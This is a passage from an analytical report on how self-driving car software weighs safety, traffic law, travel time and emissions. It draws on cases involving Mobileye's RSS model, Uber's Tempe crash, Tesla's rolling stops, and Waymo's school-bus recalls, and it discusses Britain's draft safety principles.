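At the invented rate of 60 grams per 500 m, those 2.8 empty miles emit about 540 grams of CO2, while the cleanest and dirtiest ways of driving past the vans differ by only 15 grams. Even if the 15% saving from the Los Angeles result applied to every mile, not just those near junctions, it would cut a fleet's emissions only about as much as lowering the share of miles driven empty from 44% to 34% for the same passenger miles.

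Extra travel can cancel the saving. Geary and Danks argue in *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* that people should care about total harm, roughly harm per mile times miles driven. In their hypothetical example, self-driving cars cut deaths per mile by 10%, but people travel 20% more, so deaths rise from 30,000 to 32,400 a year. By the same arithmetic, about 18% more travel would cancel a 15% cut in emissions per mile.

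Some growth in car travel is likely, because self-driving cars would let blind people travel alone and commuters work on the way. Geary and Danks think these benefits are real and so expect a tension with safety and emissions, but say nobody yet knows how large that tension is. In California, driverless taxis carried passengers for nearly five million miles a month by September 2025, compared with less than half a million a month until mid-2024, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Those figures don't settle the question, because they don't show how many riders would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home.

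### Onboard computers and the electricity supply

The computers and sensors of a self-driving car also use energy, in proportion to time rather than distance. If they draw 1 kilowatt in an electric car that needs 150 watt-hours per kilometre to move, then at an average city speed of 25 km/h they add 40 watt-hours per kilometre, or 27%, which is more than eco-driving saved in any of the three cities. At 200 watts they add only 5%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the choice of hardware can matter as much as the choice of trajectory. The computers also add slightly to the environmental harm of slow driving, because they run for longer when the trip takes longer.

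An electric car's CO2 emissions depend on how much electricity its trajectory uses and how that electricity is generated. Jayawardana and colleagues estimate that if an average of 20% of San Francisco's cars eco-drove from 2024 to 2050, emissions over that period would be about 7% lower. With the expected growth in electric and hybrid cars as well, emissions would be about 17% lower. They assume today's electricity supply for the whole period. As the supply gets cleaner, each unit of electricity that eco-driving saves will prevent less CO2, and with carbon-free electricity it would prevent almost none.

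### In the car's ranking or in rules for the fleet

The best argument for giving the car an environmental objective is that only the car can make some environmental savings. For example, it can choose how fast to approach a light that will turn green in 30 seconds, which a tax official cannot do. When such a saving doesn't lengthen the trip or make it less safe, leaving it out would be wasteful, and an environmental objective ranked last would be enough to capture it. Manufacturers can also add this objective now, whereas American federal policy no longer puts a price on carbon.

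The argument for dealing with CO2 outside the car's planner is that a tonne does the same damage wherever a car emits it, so a charge on fuel or electricity can cover it regardless of what was happening on the street. The car itself has to deal with the risk to a child behind a parked van, because that risk exists only in that place and at that moment. A carbon charge would also affect the planner indirectly, because operators would want to save energy. If the planner then added its own price for the same carbon, it would count the damage twice and give up too much travel time. Exhaust fumes are harder to deal with this way, because they do more harm beside a school than on an empty road.

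The car's ranking also can't do much about empty trips, because somebody has already sent the car out by the time its planner compares trajectories. Streetsblog California (2026) points out that robotaxi companies, unlike traditional taxi companies, control whole fleets and so should be able to route their cars to avoid excessive empty driving. A road charge for empty miles would encourage them to do so. It would probably also make passengers wait longer, because spreading idle cars around a city is one way to shorten waits. Emissions and travel time would still conflict, but a public authority could set the charge openly.

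Geary and Danks propose three regulatory responses, which regulators could combine:

- Require self-driving cars to be clearly better than human drivers, to allow for extra travel. If travel grows by 20%, harm per mile must fall by about 17% just to keep the total constant.
- Tie the number of cars or their total mileage to improvements, for example by licensing another 10,000 cars for each percentage point gained in safety.
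- Accept some extra harm for the sake of mobility, perhaps by approving the cars early only for people with impaired vision or mobility.

The second would suit emissions well because California already collects monthly mileage, though Geary and Danks admit that it needs more intrusive monitoring. A plain cap on mileage would treat a blind person's trip to the doctor the same as an empty car circling the block. A charge on empty miles avoids most of that problem.

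It seems best for the car to eco-drive when this doesn't add risk or much delay, and for fleet rules and prices to control how much driving there is.

### An expert panel on four ways to introduce the cars

*Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* (Dubljevic, List and colleagues, 2021) describes how an American panel compared policies for whole fleets by scoring many objectives at once. The panel's 19 researchers, from fields such as engineering, ethics and public policy, rated 13 possible harms and eight possible benefits. The harms included deaths, injuries to others, damage to the natural environment and time lost in traffic.

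The experts answered surveys before, during and after a workshop in February 2020. They rated each harm and benefit from 0 to 3, saw the group's results, and then rated each harm and benefit again from 1 to 10. They also assigned points for importance, which the researchers rescaled to add up to 100 for each expert. The researchers used these points to calculate a weighted sum of harms and another of benefits. The order was roughly the same on both scales.

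| Scenario | Harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| No self-driving cars | Highest | Not rated |
| Introduction without regulation | Second highest | Lowest |
| Regulation, private owners allowed | Third highest | Second highest |
| Regulation, commercial fleets only | Lowest | Highest |

On the first scale, the experts' ratings varied more for environmental damage than for any other harm. Dubljevic and colleagues suppose that the experts had different ideas of the technology and how people would use it. That explanation would fit the uncertainty about empty trips and extra travel, which would remain however heavily emissions were weighted.

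The list of objectives also counts some things twice. Traffic jams, for example, appear as a harm through lost time and again under the environmental benefit. Most of the experts were co-authors of the paper. The fleets-only scenario included "stringent inspections", so its advantage may come as much from the inspections as from who owns the cars. It scored only slightly better than regulated private ownership, and both scored clearly better than introduction without regulation. The panel's scores are therefore much stronger evidence for regulating the cars than for banning private ones.

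## Priorities set by software parameters at Mobileye, Uber, Tesla and Waymo

The American panel favoured regulating self-driving cars, but companies put them on public roads before any regulator had settled how the cars should rank safety, traffic law and time. The companies set these priorities in software, often as a single number, such as a response time in seconds or a maximum speed at a stop sign. Outsiders usually learned of these choices only after a crash, a recall or an interview.

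A car's behaviour alone doesn't show what its makers wanted. A car that drives through a stop sign may have a setting that allows this, or its cameras may have missed the sign. One way to tell is to ask whether the car would have done the same thing if it had known exactly what was around it and what would happen next. If so, the behaviour comes from a priority; otherwise, it comes from a fault in perception, prediction or some other part of the software.

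### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Mobileye published its approach before most of its competitors had published anything similar. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start with a car on a motorway with other vehicles on every side. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, so a promise of no accidents at all would mean staying in the car park. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), instead requires that the car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They based it on the duty of care in tort law, and reduced that duty to five rules:

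1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The first rule needs a definition of a safe following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine the worst case they consider reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and is accelerating during that moment. It then brakes only moderately until it stops. The distance is safe if the two cars still don't touch:

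d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_own) − v_f² / (2 × b_lead)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, b_own is the rear car's guaranteed braking, and b_lead is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may go on as before for the response time, but must then brake at b_own or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_lead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a separate proof for this case, checked with theorem-proving software. Both proofs depend on their assumptions, and neither can show that 8 m/s², for example, is the right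 assumption about other people's brakes.

RSS acts as a constraint. The car first rules out any manoeuvre that breaks the five rules, then chooses among the rest for progress and comfort. Like the nuTonomy rulebook that ranked at-fault collisions highest, RSS focuses on who causes a crash. Its distance formula has no term for injury severity, so it gives the same gap behind a motorcyclist as behind a lorry if their speeds and assumed braking are the same.

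### What half a second costs

The table compares two response times when both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

| | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 7.2 m | 14.9 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 27.7 m | 31.6 m |
| Minus the front car's stopping distance | 12.1 m | 12.1 m |
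| Safe following distance | 22.8 m | 34.4 m |
| Cars per hour in one lane | about 1,800 | about 1,270 |

The last row gives a theoretical maximum, which assumes that every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance. The additional half-second of response time reduces it by 29%. If 1,500 cars an hour arrive at the lane, no queue forms at the shorter response time, but at the longer one the queue grows by 230 cars an hour, and someone who joins it after an hour waits about 11 minutes.

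The response time depends partly on the car, because its computers and brakes need time to react. But that time varies, so somebody has to decide whether 0.5 seconds should cover nearly every case or just the usual one. The assumed braking of the car in front is a freer choice. If that car actually brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 22.8 m gap is 2.4 m too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 16 km/h. If the gap instead has to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, it must be 35 m at a response time of 0.5 seconds. That reduces road capacity about as much as doubling the response time.

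Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade soundness (how rarely reality breaks the assumptions) against usefulness, and they want regulators to set them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly interprets RSS as permitting assertive driving and forbidding aggressive driving, with the boundary between them depending on what a particular society accepts.

The fourth rule covers the street with parked vans. With the same parameters and the shorter response time, a car needs about 8 m to stop from 20 km/h, 15 m from 30 km/h and 35 m from 50 km/h. It can therefore drive at 30 km/h if it only has to allow for a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead, but not if it has to allow for one who steps out 10 m ahead. So the proof determines the speed only after someone has decided how close to the car a careless pedestrian may reasonably appear.

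Mobileye's chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, told Berk (*How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, 2024) that the trade-off between safety and speed "really affects 99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles". That is probably an exaggeration, but less of one than the attention given to the Moral Machine would suggest. He added that carmakers could adjust the software to drive more aggressively in a sports car, for example, and more cautiously in a minivan. Mobileye can also match how people already drive in each city, but he said this didn't mean it should, and that regulators should decide whether they like how people drive now.

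Offering different driving styles conflicts with the idea that society decides how much risk is acceptable. The buyer of a sports car enjoys the shorter gaps, but the people in the car ahead bear part of the risk. Most of this problem would disappear if regulators set the minimum distances and carmakers controlled only the comfort of the ride.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crossing. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator behind the wheel. The table follows the reconstructed timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

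| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it |
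| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Delay ends; sounds an alarm and starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the delay because it was approaching a junction where it had to turn right, not because of Herzberg.

For the first four seconds, the problem was perception and prediction. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not assume by default that a pedestrian away from a crossing might cross. It could have predicted this from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. When the radar first detected her, she was almost 110 m from the car, and braking at 4 m/s² would have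 stopped it in about 50 m. With perfect perception, the car would have slowed down gently and she would have survived.

Uber had deliberately designed its software to delay braking in an emergency, which its engineers defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The delay, called action suppression, lasted one second, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the car braked to the limit only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

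By rough arithmetic, the limits that kept the ride smooth and the braking moderate probably contributed as much to the severity of the crash as the one-second delay. The car had about 22 m left when the delay began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 mph, and the energy of the impact to about a fifth. But the car's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact speed at 30 to 35 mph even without the delay. The Tempe police estimated that the Volvo could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it could have stopped in about 21 m if the brakes had reached full force at once, which real brakes don't.

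Uber had a reason to avoid false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. A planner can account for this risk without a fixed delay. If c is the harm done by braking for nothing and h is the harm that braking prevents when the danger is real, the planner should brake once the probability of real danger exceeds c / (c + h). If c is a thousandth of h, that threshold is about 0.1%. Uber's software instead waited one second in every emergency, however likely the collision was.

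Uber relied mainly on the operator to intervene in an emergency. But the car gave her no warning when the delay began, and she had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

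The evidence therefore shows that a perception and prediction fault created the emergency and that a deliberate priority shaped the car's response. Uber later changed both, so that the software kept an object's history after reclassifying it and braked as hard as allowed to soften a crash. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

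### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's rolling stop is the clearest example of a deliberate priority among the four companies. From 20 October 2020, a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver has to supervise, could cross a junction with stop signs on every approach without stopping. Tesla listed the conditions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to have switched the function on, the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be good, with no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

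The car would have rolled through the sign even with perfect data on its surroundings, so this was not a fault in the ordinary sense. The conditions work like a threshold, and once the estimated danger was low enough, the software ranked saving time above obeying the sign.

Rolling through a junction at 5.6 mph saves only 1.25 seconds compared with braking to a stop and accelerating again at 2 m/s², not counting any pause. At the official American prices, that time is worth about three-quarters of a cent for one passenger, so it would justify an added risk of death of at most 0.55 in a billion per junction. The recall report contains no estimate of that risk, so nobody outside Tesla could check whether the function was worth it, even at those prices.

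Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. It removed the function with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that there were "no safety issues" because the car just slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla nevertheless called the function a safety defect, so it seems that software can count as defective under American recall law even when it works as its designers intended.

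Both sides had reasonable arguments. Many careful drivers roll through empty junctions, and the software's conditions for doing so were stricter than most drivers' habits. But a full stop gives the driver or the software time to notice someone they have missed. The conditions depended on what the car had detected, so the rule that pedestrians must be absent couldn't protect a pedestrian the cameras didn't see.

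### Tesla's speed settings

In early January 2022, Tesla added an "Assertive" driving profile. Fox Business' *Tesla recalling 54,000 Full Self-Driving vehicles that may run stop signs* quoted its on-screen description, which said the car would follow other vehicles more closely, change lanes more often to gain speed, stay in the passing lane and possibly make rolling stops. Each behavior gives up some safety margin to save some time, and the driver made that choice by selecting the profile. NHTSA's recall removed only the rolling stops.

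Speed limits later raised the same issue. While seeking approval in the European Union, Tesla promised that its cars would exceed the limit by no more than 10%, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news report from October 2026. That cap still allows speeding, and driving 10% over the limit raises the energy of a collision by 21% while saving less than 3 minutes on a trip that would take 30 minutes at the limit.

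American regulators are also looking at Tesla's speeds. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which concerns roughly 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA counts no crashes or injuries. The agency has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or reject it, so it has until about 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. The speeding is so far only alleged. Even if the videos are accurate, the software may have allowed the cars to exceed the limit, or it may have failed to detect that the lower school limit was in force. A test with an unmistakable sign and a correct map would do much to show which explanation is right.

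A larger investigation has the same gap. In October 2025 NHTSA opened one into 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua report republished by 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light. Some owners complained that the software misread the signals, which would be a perception fault. No evidence suggests that Tesla wanted its cars to run red lights. Another NHTSA investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, is more plainly about perception. It covers 3.2 million cars, and the agency moved it to engineering analysis in March 2026, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*.

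### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while children were getting on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations that school year, including one moments after a student crossed in front of the car.

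Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

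To remedy the problem, Waymo updated the software so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of a vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company installed the update between 5 and 17 November, and the recall in December covered 3,067 driving systems. Police had issued 12 citations, and no car had hit anyone.

By the test of perfect knowledge, this was a fault, because a car that predicted the bus's movements correctly would not have calculated that it was in the way. But the wrong prediction led the car to move only because the priorities were wrong too. If staying stopped had ranked higher, the car would have waited even after wrongly calculating that it was blocking the bus. Probably no one at Waymo wanted keeping out of a bus's way to rank above protecting the children getting off it. More likely, the two rules were sensible separately but had never conflicted in this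 way before, and no one had examined which one the software put first.

This case supports one argument for an explicit rulebook, since an engineer who had to rank both rules in writing would probably have noticed the conflict. But hundreds of rules form tens of thousands of pairs, and a written ranking helps little if nobody checks the pair that conflicts.

Waymo said the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, repeated the comparison the next month in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

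The update didn't end the violations. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus, which makes Waymo's comparison with people more believable but doesn't excuse the violation.

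A better ranking could not have prevented the Austin incident, because the car acted on false information about the bus. Waymo had decided that a human assistant's answer could release the car. German law gives the technical supervisor a similar power to approve a manoeuvre, and the Austin case shows the weakness of relying on such approval. A more cautious design would keep the car stopped whenever its cameras still showed an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answered. The car would then sometimes wait needlessly behind buses with broken signals.

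In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police don't see every violation. NHTSA hasn't yet established what caused the later incidents. The software could still be applying the old priority in situations the update missed, its perception could be faulty, or assistants could have made mistakes. Each of these causes would need a different fix.

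### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo also deliberately changed its priorities in 2025. Its cars in San Francisco had a reputation for being too polite, and Chris Ludwick, a product director, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said Waymo needed this to expand in such a busy city, and that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

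Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane beside a double yellow line. The law forbids both crossing the line and obstructing traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line, as most people would. nuTonomy's overtaking test involved the same conflict, but Waymo settled it for a whole fleet through software updates. A driverless car in Germany would have to stop and ask its technical supervisor.

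It is harder to tell whether the behavior in other reports was intended. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front. A passenger who had ridden in Waymos for nearly 3,000 minutes found them much more agile, but sometimes uncomfortably close to other cars. Police in San Bruno stopped one in September after it made an illegal U-turn. Ludwick declined to comment on specific violations, and Waymo denied that its cars were meant to roll through stop signs. The general shift was deliberate, but the U-turn could just as well have come from a missed sign. Nothing in the school-bus recall report connects that failure with the more assertive style.

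The change is defensible because a car that never takes its turn delays everyone behind it, and some of them may overtake it dangerously. But the benefit goes largely to passengers and to Waymo, which can carry more people, while pedestrians lose some clearance. Waymo hasn't published the old and new values of the settings it changed, such as how far away a pedestrian must be before the car moves off, so a city can't tell how much clearance its pedestrians lost or how many seconds the change saved.

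The company has been a little more specific about animals. Its product manager David Margines told Berk that the cars prioritize reducing the risk of injury to people when they encounter large animals, and that braking or swerving for small ones, such as chipmunks, can itself be dangerous. This is close to the German order of people first and animals second, though it doesn't cover medium-sized animals such as dogs and foxes.

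### Cars that learn from examples

In all these cases, somebody could at least find the relevant rule or number in the software. This may be impossible in a car trained end to end, where one neural network turns camera images directly into a trajectory or into steering and braking. In the simplest version, engineers show the network millions of recordings of human driving and adjust its internal values to make its output resemble what the drivers did:

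error = average over all recordings of (network's trajectory − driver's trajectory)²

This formula has no term for deaths, injuries, emissions or time. The drivers cared about these things, so their priorities affect the recordings, but the network learns only the resulting movements. None of its millions of internal values represents the importance of a death, and changing any of them may alter the car's behaviour in many unrelated situations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who sell a rival approach, complained in 2017 that the actions of systems developed from data can't be explained after a fatal crash.

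The result may not match any driver's priorities. Suppose 70% of drivers pass the parked vans at 40 km/h and 30% pass them at 20 km/h. A network that minimises the squared error will drive at 34 km/h, a speed no driver chose. More advanced networks can represent both groups, but engineers must then decide which group the car should follow.

Engineers still influence the priorities, but less visibly. They choose whose driving to include in the training data, and excluding every recording of a driver who speeds makes the car slower. If they then improve the network by trial and error, they need rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, so they are again choosing the weights of a weighted sum. Outsiders could learn something from published rewards, but not how the trained network behaves. In tests by Abouelazm and colleagues, the same rewards led to quite different collision rates at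 different values of a tolerance.

### Recovering priorities from behaviour

An outsider can instead infer a car's priorities by testing how it behaves. For example, a car given the four options for the street with parked vans might choose D, driving at 30 km/h with more clearance. Its choices might fit a weighted sum that counts a serious injury as 0.105 of a death and gives CO2 no weight.

- It rejected A, which takes 30 seconds longer and lowers the risk of death by 4 in a billion. So a death counts for less than 30 / (4 × 10⁻⁹) seconds, or about 238 years of travel time.
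- It rejected C, which saves 24 seconds but adds deaths and injuries equivalent to 44 deaths per billion trips. So a death counts for more than 24 / (4.4 × 10⁻⁸) seconds, or about 17 years.

A single choice thus puts the value of a death between 17 and 238 years of travel time, a range that includes the official American figure of 72 years. More tests at other speeds and on other streets would narrow the range. If tests put the value above 100 years on one street and below 50 on another, no single set of weights could explain the car's behaviour. The car would then be protecting people better on some streets than on others for no stated reason.

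However, the calculation uses the tester's estimates of risk, which may differ from the car's. A car that underestimates a danger by a factor of ten behaves just like one that estimates it correctly but gives a death a tenth of the weight. An inspector can tell the two apart by looking up the estimated probability in a car with a separate planner, but an end-to-end car may have no such number. Testers can still partly distinguish the two cases by making the danger obvious. If the car slows down sharply once a pedestrian stands in full view beside the vans, it probably hadn't recognised the hidden danger. If it hardly slows down, it probably gives the danger too little weight.

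Tests also can't distinguish a strict ranking from a weighted sum with very large weights, because both give the same order for any short list of options. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since a regulator mainly needs to know what the car does across the risks it will meet.

Rare behaviour is a more serious problem. If a car does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 encounters with a school bus, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 test encounters will miss it. About 30,000 encounters would reduce that chance to 5%. Simulation makes that many encounters practical, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may not be accurate for the next, because the new version may behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

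Waymo's recall shows why the tests must be repeated. A test in July 2025 would have found that its cars stayed stopped for school buses, and the same test in September might have found that they didn't, although the engineers hadn't changed the rule about priority vehicles. A regulator could keep a fixed set of conflicts between rules, perhaps starting from a benchmark such as ScenicRules, and require manufacturers to run it before every release. It would need to add new conflicts regularly and keep some secret, because a network can learn to pass a known test.

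A manufacturer can also set explicit limits on a neural network that drives the car. RSS doesn't depend on how the rest of the car works, so a separate program can calculate the safe distance and brake whenever the network's trajectory would violate it. The response time and assumed braking are then again numbers that people can read and a regulator can set. Within those limits, the network's training still determines how the car drives, including how fast it passes the vans when the rules allow several speeds.

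## Britain's draft safety principles and public accountability

Britain plans to judge self-driving cars by how they behave on the road, so its regulators may not need to identify a car's priorities from its neural network. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must decide whether a car can drive itself "safely and legally", guided by a statement of safety principles that the Act also requires. The draft statement is in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June.

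By mid-October 2026 no final statement had reached Parliament. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a note from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, the department still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect. Wright (2026) writes in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* that the act should be fully in force in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run pilot services.

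Under the act, a car needs type approval, which covers technical and environmental standards, and then authorisation. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the safety principles when applying the "self-driving test" for authorisation. The act separately requires a yearly assessment of how all authorised cars have performed, including how far they have met the principles.

The act also gives the statement two aims. Authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

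### Ten principles in no stated order

In shortened form, the draft requires self-driving cars to:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to Britain's road rules
2. keep control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
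8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The transport secretary has to consider all ten principles, which the draft numbers but does not rank. If the numbering were a ranking, following the Highway Code would take priority over saving a life. In a rulebook where none of the ten rules is ranked against another, a car that does better on one rule and worse on another is neither better nor worse overall.

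Some apparent conflicts between obeying the law and making progress aren't real. For example, British drivers may cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, such as a broken-down van, if the road is clear. Mounting the pavement is a harder case. A car that hits a cyclist when it could have mounted an empty pavement satisfies principle 1 but not principle 6. Most respondents to the Law Commission's earlier consultation would have let the car mount the pavement as a last resort, but the draft doesn't include that exception.

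Principles 3 and 5 can also conflict. If a car's sensors detect a child's feet under a parked van, the car should brake, but the driver behind sees no reason for it and may run into the car. Most people would want the car to brake anyway. The draft leaves whoever writes the software and whoever assesses it to decide which principle matters more.

techUK supports the draft but asks for further guidance, and wants assessors to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Some flexibility is unavoidable with ten unranked principles. But if assessors settle each conflict separately and don't publish their reasons, Britain will end up with a ranking that nobody outside the process can read.

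None of the ten principles mentions emissions or travel time. Type approval covers the vehicle's environmental standards, but not how much time a car should give up to save fuel. The principles account for travel time only indirectly, by comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, who also care how long a trip takes.

### What principle 6 allows

Principle 6 is the closest the draft comes to a rule about distributing risk. Under it, a car should seek to minimise risk to its occupants and to other road users, while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". If a risk arises, the car should seek to minimise the potential for harm. Unlike section 1e of the German act, the principle does not put human life first or forbid weighing personal characteristics.

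In the invented city of walkers and car users, software that always spared the larger group cut total deaths by a third but raised the risk to walkers from 20 to 24 per million. Because principle 6 uses the word "disproportionate", the manufacturer could argue that this 20% increase is proportionate to the fall in deaths. Elsewhere in the consultation, the Department for Transport writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule this software out. The department could remove the doubt by leaving "disproportionate" out of the final statement.

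The draft also doesn't specify the baseline for an "increase". Suppose a human driver passing parked vans at 30 km/h exposes pedestrians to an 8 in a billion risk of death, and a self-driving car with faster reactions halves that risk at the same speed. The car could then speed up until the risk was back at 8 in a billion. No group would be worse off than with human drivers, but the passengers would get the whole benefit of the better technology as saved time. The duty to minimise risk seems to forbid this, but taken literally it would also require the car to drive extremely slowly.

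### The careful and competent driver

British criminal law already uses this standard, defining careless driving as driving below the level expected of a competent and careful driver. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, had consulted on three standards for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When the previous government proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

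The standard is higher than it sounds, because average driving includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose these people drive 10% of all miles and have ten crashes per million miles, while everyone else has one. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car with 1.5 crashes per million miles would be 21% safer than the average but still less safe than the careful drivers.

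The act would have allowed a higher standard, but the Department for Transport did not choose one. It says that nobody has defined what "higher than careful and competent" would mean, and that respondents mostly suggested the same behaviours for it as for the lower standard. It also says that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules, which could slow authorisation and delay any safety benefits.

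Critics replied that the standard is unambitious for a machine that never gets tired and can see in every direction, and that it may reduce public support for the cars. MPs on the House of Commons Transport Committee had made a similar criticism before the act, according to Auto Express' *Self-driving car tech could add to congestion and bring new dangers*. The consultancy DG Cities found in a survey that a higher standard could significantly increase support.

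The argument about delay is reasonable if the cars are much safer than average, because each year without them then means more deaths. It's a weaker argument against raising the standard later. The draft calls careful and competent driving a minimum but includes no plan for raising it.

### No numerical target and no principle on explanations

Some people wanted a numerical safety target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport decided against one, mainly because it has to authorise a car before casualty figures are available, since those come only once the cars are on the road. Risk also differs between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

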